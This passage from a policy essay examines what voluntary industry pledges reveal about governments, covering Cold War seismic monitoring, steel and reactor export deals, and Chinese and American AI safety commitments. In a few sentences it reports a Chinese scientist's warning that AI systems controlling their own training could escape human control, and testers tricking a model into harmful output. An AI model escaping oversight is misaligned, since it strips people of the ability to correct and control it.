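The Japanese government did make its own promise on steel in 1984, when it agreed to restrain exports for five years. It directed the industry to form an export association and said it was prepared to impose compulsory licences on firms that disobeyed. It took responsibility openly, rather than keeping its role deniable, at least partly because of American antitrust law. Private exporters who agree on quotas among themselves risk expensive lawsuits under that law, and a government order gave the Japanese companies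 some protection.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Unlike the steel producers, who promised to do less, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed in 1986 to do something new, which the Soviet government had to permit on some of its most secret territory.

The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear tests in 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. President Ronald Reagan refused, partly because his administration said nobody could verify a ban. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the project aimed to show that verification was not an obstacle to a moratorium or ban.

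The stations in Kazakhstan could be up to 125 miles from the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. American scientists would take turns staying there in pairs, according to *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, a newspaper report from that July. No foreigners had ever made independent measurements of this kind on Soviet soil.

NRDC was private, but the Academy answered to the Soviet government, so this case is closer to semi-official diplomacy than to a company's pledge. Even so, the Academy's signature did not guarantee the state's consent. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts that the armed forces strongly opposed the project. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, had to lobby both them and Gorbachev. For six weeks after the signing, an American official could reasonably have wondered whether the Soviet Union would let the equipment into the country.

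In the CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA*, dated 9 July 1986, leaders of the ruling party formally approved the scientists' agreement and instructed the foreign ministry to tell the Americans that the Soviet government supported it and would take steps to carry it out. They based the decision on a memo from a group that included the defence minister and the head of the ministry that built nuclear weapons. A team from three American universities set up the first station the same day, according to Berger, Brune and colleagues in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*.

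Moscow therefore gave up its deniability almost at once. It also wanted publicity, and the resolution ordered the propaganda department to promote the project with an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, and a television report from one of the stations.

#### How much the permission cost

The armed forces obtained a concession that the Americans would have to switch off the monitors if the Soviet Union resumed testing. A government that planned to resume could therefore admit the scientists, benefit from the publicity and have the stations shut down before they recorded a test.

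Some invented numbers illustrate how much the clause mattered. Suppose a Soviet leadership that wanted a test ban had a 60% chance of admitting the monitors, and one that wanted only propaganda had a 20% chance. The likelihood ratio is 3, so seeing the monitors admitted would raise an observer's belief that the leadership was sincere from 30% to 56%. If the switch-off clause made the project safer for an insincere leadership and raised its chance of admitting them to 40%, the ratio would fall to 1.5 and the observer's belief would rise only to 39%.

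But the clause didn't protect everything the generals wanted to hide. NRDC also planned to collect data that would improve foreign estimates of the size of Soviet explosions, which a treaty limited to 150 kilotons. Once American seismologists knew how waves travelled through the rock around Semipalatinsk, they could use that knowledge to judge later tests from farther away, even if Moscow switched off the monitors. Moscow therefore gave up more secrecy than the clause suggests, which made its permission a more credible signal.

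#### What the Americans made of it

The American government did not openly oppose the project but doubted that it would lead to a test ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*. One of the scientists said in the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* that he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives beyond science, but that the experiments could still be valuable.

He was right about the motives, as the party's publicity orders confirm. But a government that sincerely wanted a ban would also have had good reason to seek publicity.

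In December 1986, Soviet officials drafted a resolution to announce that the moratorium would expire on 1 January 1987 and to have the defence ministry propose new tests within a week (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1986). Testing resumed in February 1987. This seemed to support the sceptics, but Moscow had never promised to stop testing permanently, even though it had accepted the monitors. Its conduct fits a government that would stop only if Washington did.

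Soviet cooperation on verification outlasted the moratorium. In September 1987, 14 American scientists went to the region and set off three large chemical explosions with Soviet colleagues to test how well the stations could detect them. In 1988 each government let the other's experts measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, and in 1990 the two countries agreed on detailed verification rules for the 150-kiloton treaty. Амрамина and Пилипенко, in *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project, argue that it helped stalled talks advance and that scientists and private groups can achieve what politicians cannot. The order of events fits that claim, but Gorbachev wanted arms control for many other reasons, and the talks might have advanced without the seismologists.

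#### A refusal that meant something else

Moscow's refusals were harder to interpret than its permissions. The Pentagon claimed that the Soviet test range at Sary Shagan had lasers that could attack satellites. In February 1987 Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to see the site, and the Central Committee turned him down within a week. An American who heard of this would probably have concluded that the Pentagon's claim was true.

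Hoffman found the actual reason for the refusal in the party's files, where staff had warned that visitors would quickly see how old the equipment was. When American scientists visited in 1989, the physicist Frank von Hippel found lasers equivalent to industrial ones on sale in the West. The refusal had concealed weakness, so an observer who treated it as proof of an aggressive programme would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

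### The reactor exporters' principles

Governments have sometimes allowed company promises that required them to give up very little. In September 2011, companies that sell nuclear power plants abroad announced principles of conduct, following talks that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation in Washington, had convened since 2008. The companies came from countries that compete hard for reactor sales, including the United States, France, Japan and South Korea. Russia's state-owned exporter also took part in the talks.

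The principles cover safety, physical security, the environment and waste, compensation for accidents, non-proliferation and business ethics. For instance, before signing a contract, a company should consider whether the customer's country has, or will have in time, a capable nuclear regulator and an agreement to accept international inspections. The principles are voluntary, so a company faces no legal penalty for ignoring them.

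Several of the companies, including France's Areva and South Korea's KEPCO, were mostly owned by their governments. Those governments could easily have stopped their companies from joining, but their permission is weak evidence of their intentions because they had already accepted most of the important limits themselves. Since 1992, the main supplier governments had required most customers to place all their nuclear material under international inspection. A government that cared only about sales would have lost little by letting its company pledge to follow rules that already applied to it.

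The companies had commercial reasons too. The announcement came six months after the Fukushima disaster, a reminder that an accident at one vendor's reactor can hurt orders for all of them. Each company may also have feared losing contracts to a less careful competitor that asked fewer questions, and a joint promise eases that fear whatever the governments prefer.

It is hard to find a government that changed its policy because of something it learned about a rival from these principles. Anyone who read them as a sign of general nuclear responsibility would have been shocked in March 2022, when Russian troops attacked and seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. That October, Vladimir Putin ordered the creation of a Russian state company to run it. The seizure did not break the principles, because they cover exports and not how the Russian state treats a reactor in a war.

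### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022, six robotics companies published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots, which can do many tasks and move over rough ground. The companies included Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the robot dog Spot, and Unitree, from Hangzhou, China. They also promised not to help anyone else arm the robots, to review customers' plans where possible, and to look into technical features that would make the robots harder to arm. They added that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

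The Chinese government had no visible part in the letter. Unitree was still a fairly small company, so officials may not have noticed the letter.

In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during a joint exercise with Cambodia. Outside observers identified robot dogs in the footage as Unitree models by their appearance, which is decent evidence of who built them but not of who sold them to the army or who attached the gun. Unitree has said it does not sell to the Chinese military.

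The denial could be true, because Unitree's smaller robots are consumer products that an army can buy through a dealer. In 2023, American marines fired a rocket launcher from a four-legged robot that appeared to be a Unitree Go1, but that doesn't mean the company was helping the Pentagon. Showing that Unitree broke its promise would require more than a photograph: a contract, a delivery record or proof that its engineers helped with the weapon.

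The footage is much better evidence about the state than the pledge is. The Chinese armed forces wanted armed robot dogs, and state television willingly showed them to the world, even though this embarrassed a Chinese company that had promised the opposite. The pledge had told observers almost nothing about Beijing's preferences, because the army could use the robots without the maker's consent.

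The army also had other suppliers. A state-owned arms manufacturer displayed its own "robot wolves" at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. Tolerating Unitree's promise would have been a real concession if the army had depended on Unitree alone, but Beijing had little reason to object. It does not seem to have held the promise against the company, whose founder was among the few entrepreneurs who spoke at a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025.

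### What made the difference

The steel letters contained the most measurable promise of the four. American trade statistics showed whether the producers had kept it, and both sides could work out how much to deduct the next year. The robot makers' promise to review customers' plans can't be checked this way. But the precision of the steel promise mainly helped Washington judge the companies. The Japanese producers made up for their 1969 excess, which is good evidence that they took the arrangement seriously but reveals little about what their government would have wanted without the threat of American quotas.

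The seismic agreement was better evidence of a government's intentions than the reactor and robot promises, because Moscow had to overrule its own armed forces and let foreigners gather data it could never take back. A government could allow the other two promises without changing its plans.

In two of the cases, governments took official steps, but too late to help anyone interpret the original promise. American officials waited two years after the first seismic station for the joint measurements of 1988, and 16 years after the steel letters for Tokyo's own commitment. An observer can look for smaller steps sooner, such as a foreign ministry's message of support.

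Four cases can't establish a rule, and these four are well known for reasons that make them a biased sample. The seismic project is famous partly because arms control succeeded afterwards. If Gorbachev had lost power in 1987, historians might now describe it as a publicity stunt. The robot pledge is well known because of a striking video, but a company that quietly turned away a military customer would probably go unnoticed. A fairer test would examine every such promise in an industry over a set period, with the sample chosen before anyone knew how the promises turned out.

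The records needed for that test are often missing. In 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles gave Congress a list of ten products on which exporting countries had imposed voluntary quotas since 1953. Leventhal examined the list 16 years later and found that it did not specify the kind of restraints, when they began or how long they lasted.

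## What do Chinese companies' AI pledges reveal about Beijing?

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to limit the risks from their most advanced models. The only Chinese company among them was Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up that Tsinghua University researchers founded in 2019. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union endorsed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China was not one of the 27. Chinese officials attended the ministers' meetings but stayed out of the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), and The Independent also reported that China did not sign.

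Zhipu had agreed to a fairly strict pledge. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a framework for measuring its models' risks, including the thresholds at which it would consider those risks intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

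China's missing signature on the ministers' statement is poor evidence that Beijing preferred speed. One could see a division of labour, with a company promising restraint so that Beijing didn't have to, but China might also have stayed away because it objected to something in the statement. Ministers accepted that governments had a role in setting frameworks for the most advanced models, planned to share test data through AI safety institutes, which China did not yet have, and affirmed international human rights law. An objection to any one of these would have been enough. China had also joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk six months earlier, as Singer noted, so it did not refuse such statements on principle.

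Zhipu's signature is not much better evidence that Beijing preferred restraint. Chinese officials were at the summit and must have known about the pledge by the second day, so they tolerated it, but nothing public suggests that they encouraged it. According to Singer, the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and none of them signed at Seoul. If Beijing had wanted its companies to speak for it there, more than one start-up would probably have signed. Zhipu also had its own reasons to sign, since a young company gains standing from appearing on a list with Google and OpenAI.

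A second Chinese start-up, 01.AI, had joined by February 2025 (MLex, 2025). The original signatories had promised to publish their frameworks before a summit in Paris that month. Later that year, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) described compliance as patchy worldwide and added that none of the Chinese signatories had done what they promised. The Chinese government had signed nothing at Seoul, so the companies' failure did not break a government commitment.

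### Seventeen companies and a state institute

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made a broader promise at home by signing the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, along with a subsidiary of ByteDance and units of the state-owned telephone companies China Telecom and China Mobile. The prominent start-ups Moonshot and StepFun did not sign.

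Each company promised to put someone in charge of safety and set up a team to assess risks. Before releasing or updating a model, it would carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It would also guard its training data against tampering, test its computer systems for weaknesses, and tell the public about its models' abilities, limitations and risks. The companies also promised research on newer dangers, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. They would set their own baselines for acceptable risk, and the document includes no penalty for ignoring it.

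The Alliance is an industry group, but it isn't independent of the state. Singer described it as guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry, announced the commitments and serves as the Alliance's secretariat. That puts the pledge on the "convening" rung. State ownership of the two telephone companies that signed ties the pledge a little more closely to the state, but no minister signed it on the government's behalf.

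Singer found that the commitments closely resembled the Seoul ones and sometimes used identical language, but left out the thresholds and therefore the promise to stop. He suggested that officials might have seen red lines as too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show it was embracing AI after a harsh crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic.

The omission is more informative than most of what the companies promised. At Seoul, Zhipu had already accepted a promise to stop, so the drafters knew that at least one Chinese company would agree to it. They may have left it out because officials did not want it, or because 17 companies would not agree to what one had accepted. Either way, the ministry's institute did not insist on it.

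The Alliance's earlier work was also a reason to take the pledge more seriously than its wording suggests. In 2019 and 2020, its working groups, led by CAICT officials, produced recommendations and an earlier self-discipline pledge. According to Singer, these became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This history made it reasonable to expect binding rules on the safety of advanced models within a few years, but the next development was another voluntary text.

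### A second pledge or a work plan?

CAICT, Tsinghua University and two other institutes released the new text on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They issued it under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) kept the first five commitments from December and changed the sixth, which now commits signatories to do more to assess the misuse of AI in high-risk situations but no longer mentions agents and robots. It also added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation.

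CAICT and the Alliance also opened a website about how companies were carrying out the original pledge. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counted five new signatories on the site, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE, for a total of 22. The site summarised 43 common practices that CAICT had begun collecting in March. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic, with little detail about what individual companies did.

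AI Frontiers treated the July text as a second round of commitments and pointed out that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. If DeepSeek had signed the first pledge but refused to sign this one, that would be a striking fact about China's most famous AI company, and perhaps about what officials would let it refuse. The opposing view is that the July text was only a plan for the Alliance's future work. Companies had not signed it because nobody had yet asked them to, and DeepSeek and others had just reported on how they were keeping the first pledge.

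CAICT's own notice doesn't fully fit either account. The text is worded as a pledge, which its issuers "solemnly launch" and will treat as their code of conduct. But the issuers are the members of CnAISDA, mostly universities and research institutes, and the notice lists no companies. It describes the next step as work with "the signing companies" to put the Framework into practice through disclosure and testing, which does sound like a plan. Concordia AI described the five newcomers as joining the original 17, so DeepSeek was apparently still on the list, and its absence from the July text is not evidence that it refused anything.

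The text also belongs on the "convening" rung, although officials were more closely involved. A director from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, spoke at the launch and said that institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI noted that no official had publicly confirmed this before. His remark made it harder for Beijing to disown the network, though he did not commit the state to its promises.

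### Two pacts on AI agents

The pledges of 2026 were narrower. In July, an association of Chinese internet companies released a pact on how AI agents collect, process and use personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's cloud business and 27 others were the first to sign, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). China has had a general law on personal information since 2021, which probably already required much of what the companies promised.

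CAICT and 19 other organisations issued their convention on AI agents that November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Of the eight measures ChinaTechNews listed, four concern safety in some sense: ways to verify agents, defences against attack, internal oversight and user protection. The other four are about building infrastructure to connect agents, making them work across companies' platforms, spreading them through industry faster and widening access. Many of the companies promising this faster deployment had named agents as a possible source of uncontrollable behaviour in December 2024, less than two years earlier.

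| Pledge | Who organised it | Chinese companies involved | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The British and South Korean governments | Zhipu, later 01.AI | Tolerating |
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | The AI Industry Alliance and CAICT | 17, later 22 | Convening |
| Commitments Framework, July 2025 | CAICT and other members of CnAISDA | None signed it separately | Convening, with an official present |
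| Data-protection pact, July 2026 | An internet industry association | 31 | Encouraging, or convening if the association counts as a public body |
| Convention on AI agents, November 2026 | CAICT and a national federation of internet associations | Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and others | Convening, with signs of instructing |

State involvement mostly increases down the table, but the promises do not get stricter. The only promise that could have forced a company to abandon a model is the one in which the Chinese state had the smallest visible role.

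### Thirty-one models out of 857

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a study that seemed to show the pledges had made little difference. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarised a Reuters report on the study, the researchers found a published safety result that they could match to the specific model for 31 of them. Only nine of those models had such a result available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

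These numbers don't measure how often the companies broke their promises. In December 2024 the companies promised to test their models, not to publish the results, and they may have run many tests privately. Two of the nine developers, Moonshot and StepFun, had not signed. The count also starts in 2021, almost four years before the pledge. At about 95 models per company, it probably includes many smaller versions of the same system, for which a developer might reasonably rely on one set of tests.

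The 813 models without any disclosure are harder to explain. The signatories did promise to tell the public about their models' risks, through model documentation or service agreements, which they can do without publishing test scores. A fair test of the pledge would look only at the main models that signatories released after December 2024 and check whether they came with a description of their risks. If most didn't, the companies would have broken a promise they could easily have kept.

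The count also leaves out tests by outside organisations. In July 2025 CAICT released coding-safety ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model from 2025 had become far more likely to produce harmful content when testers tried to trick it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested 18 leading models from China and elsewhere for warning signs such as help with biological weapons. The American government's AI testing centre has also evaluated a Zhipu model (CAISI, 2026).

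CAICT's tests are better evidence about the state than the SemiAnalysis count, because a ministry's own institute ran them. They show that officials can find out which models are dangerous. But CAICT reported most of its results without naming the models, so foreign governments can't tell which ones are dangerous. CAICT may have had to withhold the names to get companies to take part. Withholding them also suggests that the tests are meant mainly to help Chinese developers and regulators, since reassuring foreigners would have required the names.

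According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), several people in China blame limited safety testing on American chip restrictions, which they say leave laboratories with less computing power for safety work. A shortage of computing power may explain why some tests are missing, but it can't explain why companies don't publish the results they have.

A company's poor record on safety is weak evidence of what its government wants. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: DeepSeek, the American firm xAI and the French firm Mistral. Mistral came last, although the European Union has gone further than most governments in regulating AI.

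### Is Beijing becoming more worried?

The most hopeful interpretation of the pledges is that Chinese leaders are becoming seriously worried about catastrophic risks and are using companies to prepare for rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that China had begun to talk more concretely about such risks while still investing heavily in AI, and it treated the launch of CnAISDA as important evidence. In its founding document, CnAISDA called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might threaten human existence.

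The 2025 Shanghai conference offered more support. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Zheng Nanning, a scientist, warned that systems in charge of their own training could escape human control. He had briefed the Politburo, the small group of officials at the top of the Communist Party, on AI that April, so its members had chosen to hear from someone who holds this view. Outsiders don't know whether he gave them the same warning or whether they agreed with it.

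But much of this evidence comes from a few people. Yu is also secretary-general of the Alliance, and CAICT had a leading part in the pledges of 2024, 2025 and November 2026, so his speech and the texts his institute drafted are not independent evidence of what Chinese leaders think. They could equally show that one institute, with its ministry's consent, is trying out rules that others in Beijing have not accepted.

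CnAISDA's modest resources fit this second account. In 2025, AI Frontiers reported that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. A government alarmed about AI would presumably have given it more. But the earlier rules on deepfakes grew out of the Alliance's work, so an experiment by a few institutions can still become national policy. One way to tell the two accounts apart is to check whether agencies with no stake in the original pledge begin to use it, for instance whether the police or the military cite the commitments in their own rules.

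### Safety for whom?

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, argued that Singer was wrong to see a consensus between Chinese and Western companies, because in China "AI safety" also means keeping models politically obedient. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and the Party uses it when discussing threats to its own rule.

The group's main evidence is a set of standards that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued in March 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December pledge had contributed to these standards, and all 17 could have known about the drafting, which had begun by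 February 2024.

The China Media Project also asked chatbots from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject that a set of sample test questions treats as a threat to national unity. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's chatbots named no programmes and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's recommended a few but added similar praise.

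This is good evidence that Chinese companies test for political content and that the tests work, but weaker evidence about what the December pledge means, because the pledge does not mention socialist values. It covers tampered training data, openly released models and uncontrollable agents, none of which has much to do with censorship. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests covered hazards similar to those that worry Western laboratories and did not count politically sensitive answers as a danger, as the newsletter Lingua Sinica acknowledged.

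The two kinds of testing come from different parts of the Chinese state. The internet regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, whereas CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory can only persuade companies. That probably explains why Asia Society found in 2026 that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance and that the authorities still focused mainly on information security and content. Foreign officials therefore can't assume that a Chinese company that promises red-teaming will check whether its model helps people make pathogens, because asking the model about Taiwan would satisfy the pledge as written.

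### What the English version says

The pledges may also have been aimed at foreign opinion from the start. The bilingual text of July 2025 offers slight evidence of this. The Chinese version describes promises of self-discipline as essential for winning the trust of *society*, while the same sentence in the English version refers to "the trust of the international community". The English text of December 2024 has a similar phrase about the global community.

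A translator may have just chosen a grander expression. But the change fits the occasion, since CAICT launched the Framework before an international audience and its notice reported that foreign colleagues had praised China's work on voluntary commitments. AI Frontiers found that CnAISDA was mainly a body for talking to foreigners. Many observers had expected an institute that would test models at home after the Communist Party called in 2024 for a "safety supervision system" for AI.

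Image-making explains the 2026 pledges less well. Few foreign governments worry about how Chinese AI agents handle Chinese users' personal data, and the association released the pact on this at a forum in Beijing. Domestic regulation is a more likely motive for that pact. The July 2025 text, with its new commitment to international dialogue, most resembles diplomacy.

No single interpretation fits all five pledges. The best overall account is probably that a few institutions under the industry ministry were developing standards they hoped would become policy, and that more senior officials let them because the pledges also made China look responsible. For this account to hold, officials must have had some concern about AI, but they need not have wanted to slow it down. In December 2024, the companies promised to use safety to support "high-quality development", an aim shared by a government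 that wants AI to develop quickly.

### Did foreigners learn anything they didn't already know?

A pledge is useful to an observer only if it adds something to what the government has said or done openly. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, 14 months before the Alliance's commitments. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risks published in the same month as the pledge, noted that the initiative called for preventing risks and making AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. The Party called for its supervision system in July 2024. Anyone who followed these statements already knew that Beijing officially wanted safer AI along with rapid growth.

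The promise to test advanced models before release went somewhat further than the law. In an interview that ChinAI summarised in 2026, the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan explained that China's rules for frontier AI did not require regular red-teaming and relied mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government. So the pledge gave foreigners an early look at a practice that CAICT wanted but the state had not imposed. The Alliance had turned pledges into rules before, but more than a year after the companies signed this one, the state had still not made testing compulsory, which is a reason to doubt that the same would happen here.

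Official statements in July 2025 were broader than the companies' pledge. On the day CAICT released the Framework, Premier Li Qiang told the same conference that humans must always control AI, and the organisers published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. It proposed shared platforms for safety tests, exchanges of information about threats, and emergency procedures. Concordia AI cautioned that the plan was issued in the conference's name and named no agency to carry it out, so Beijing had kept some distance even from its own proposals. The plan also encouraged faster development, and the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) emphasised the plan's support for bold experimentation and the open sharing of technology. A foreign government could learn more about Beijing's mixture of aims from this plan than from the companies' seven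 commitments.

The same was true a year later. On 13 July 2026, the day TechNode reported the data-protection pact, the South China Morning Post described a state-led project to build a safety benchmark for large models (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). A benchmark can become a condition for selling a model, so it deserves more weight than a pact among companies. By then, foreign governments could also ask about Beijing's intentions more directly. Xi and Donald Trump were due to discuss AI safety that autumn, according to *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026).

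Taken together, the pledges should hardly change an observer's belief about whether Beijing prefers restraint, because a government that prefers it and one that doesn't would have been about equally likely to allow them. They were more useful for learning how the system works. They showed which institute drafts the rules, which companies take part when it asks, and that its drafters left out a promise to stop.

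A decision that went against the interests of China's champion firms would be much more informative, and Beijing was considering one in the summer of 2026. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported that officials were weighing controls on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and chip designs. Such controls could hurt companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have won users around the world by giving their weights away. They would also be hard to reconcile with Xi's speech on AI that July, which a commentator in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* took as a forceful defence of openness. But a government might restrict weights just to keep its best technology from rivals. The controls would be evidence of restraint only if they limited what Chinese companies may build, and not just what they may share with foreigners.

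## What do American companies' AI pledges reveal about Washington?

American companies don't need their government's permission to promise restraint. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies' speech as well as people's, so officials who dislike a pledge usually can't lawfully forbid it. In the earlier formula, the chance that the state blocks a pledge is therefore close to zero whether the state prefers restraint or speed. If we set it to zero in the loose-control example and change nothing else, the chance of a pledge is 0.84 under a restraint-preferring state and 0.82 under a speed-preferring one. A pledge then raises the observer's belief that the state prefers restraint from 30% to less than 31%.

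Officials reveal more about their intentions when they act without having to. Since 2023, Washington has brought companies together to make pledges, endorsed pledges, contradicted them in public and punished a company for keeping to one.

### The commitments of 2023

In July 2023, President Joe Biden's White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Two of the September signatories, Cohere and Stability AI, were based in Canada and Britain, so a company's pledge to the White House didn't always indicate its own government's intentions.

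The companies promised to have testers attack their models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, report on what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and help build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. None of these promises required a company to stop or slow down, and the last was a promise to build more AI, so a government that wanted its companies to race ahead could have asked for the same ones.

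In October 2023, about three months after the July commitments, Biden signed an executive order that included mandatory requirements for AI developers. A foreign official who had taken the commitments as a sign of coming rules would have been right, though Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) noted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody undid the commitments when the order was revoked. The companies had said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, so the commitments had no expiry date. From 2025, then, 16 companies' promises remained in place under an administration that had neither requested nor cancelled them, and they were evidence only of what its predecessor had wanted. This is the type shift that Patell and Guest described,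 and it is easy to miss in a company's pledge because the text stays the same.

#### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the companies had kept their promises. The commitments were too vague to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They split the promise on research into social risks, for instance, into four indicators, including whether the company took steps to protect children. Applying all 30 indicators to 16 companies required 480 decisions.

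A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers read blog posts, technical reports and safety policies dated before the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks and press reports.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, took the top six places, and each scored at least 60%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

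A company could score zero without breaking its word. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Some promises also fitted some companies badly. Meta scored zero on weight security, but it had deliberately released the weights of many of its models. The study therefore measured how much companies had shown the public, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they often couldn't tell whether the commitments had changed what companies did.

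The White House set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. For a foreign government, this finding is more useful than the companies' scores because it reflects a choice by officials. It suggests that the administration either was content to have the promises without checking them or expected binding rules to take over soon. The executive order supports the second explanation, but only for the most powerful models.

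### The quarrel over military use

The clearest case of punishment came in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of people inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained both exceptions in a public statement on 26 February. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but that current AI was too unreliable to control them.

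According to Amodei's statement, the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make it remove the limits. He pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the Pentagon would be treating the company's model as both dangerous and essential.

On 27 February Trump announced on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the same day that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

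Washington's reaction to Anthropic's limits showed foreign governments that its defence leaders disliked a company's restraint enough to threaten a supplier they were already using. If Washington had ignored the limits, those governments would have learned almost nothing from them. As a hypothetical example of how strong such evidence can be, suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a government prefers restraint to speed. A government that prefers speed punishes 10% of companies that restrict military use, and one that prefers restraint punishes 1%. Seeing such a company punished would lower the observer's estimate to about 4%, while seeing it go unpunished would raise it only to 32%.

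These numbers are based on the assumption that officials punish a company because of its limits, but officials may also have disliked the company. Amodei had long argued for slower development, and by September Basu described him as a bogeyman of Trump's political movement. If such hostility adds ten percentage points to the chance of punishment under either kind of government, the chances become 20% and 11%, and a punishment lowers the observer's belief only to 19%.

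OpenAI's conduct gives some support to this second account. On the evening of Trump's order, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. He said that it ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If the Pentagon would accept those limits from OpenAI, it can't have objected simply to the limits. But Anthropic wanted limits of its own, while OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and tied its limits largely to existing law and policy, which the government can change.

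The Pentagon also said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement. It said it objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could do. A Chinese official should probably take the dispute as strong evidence that the Pentagon wanted to decide for itself how to use AI, and as weaker evidence that it planned to build the particular weapons Anthropic had in mind. The dispute is even weaker evidence of whether the White House would accept limits on the size or speed of new models, because those limits were not at issue.

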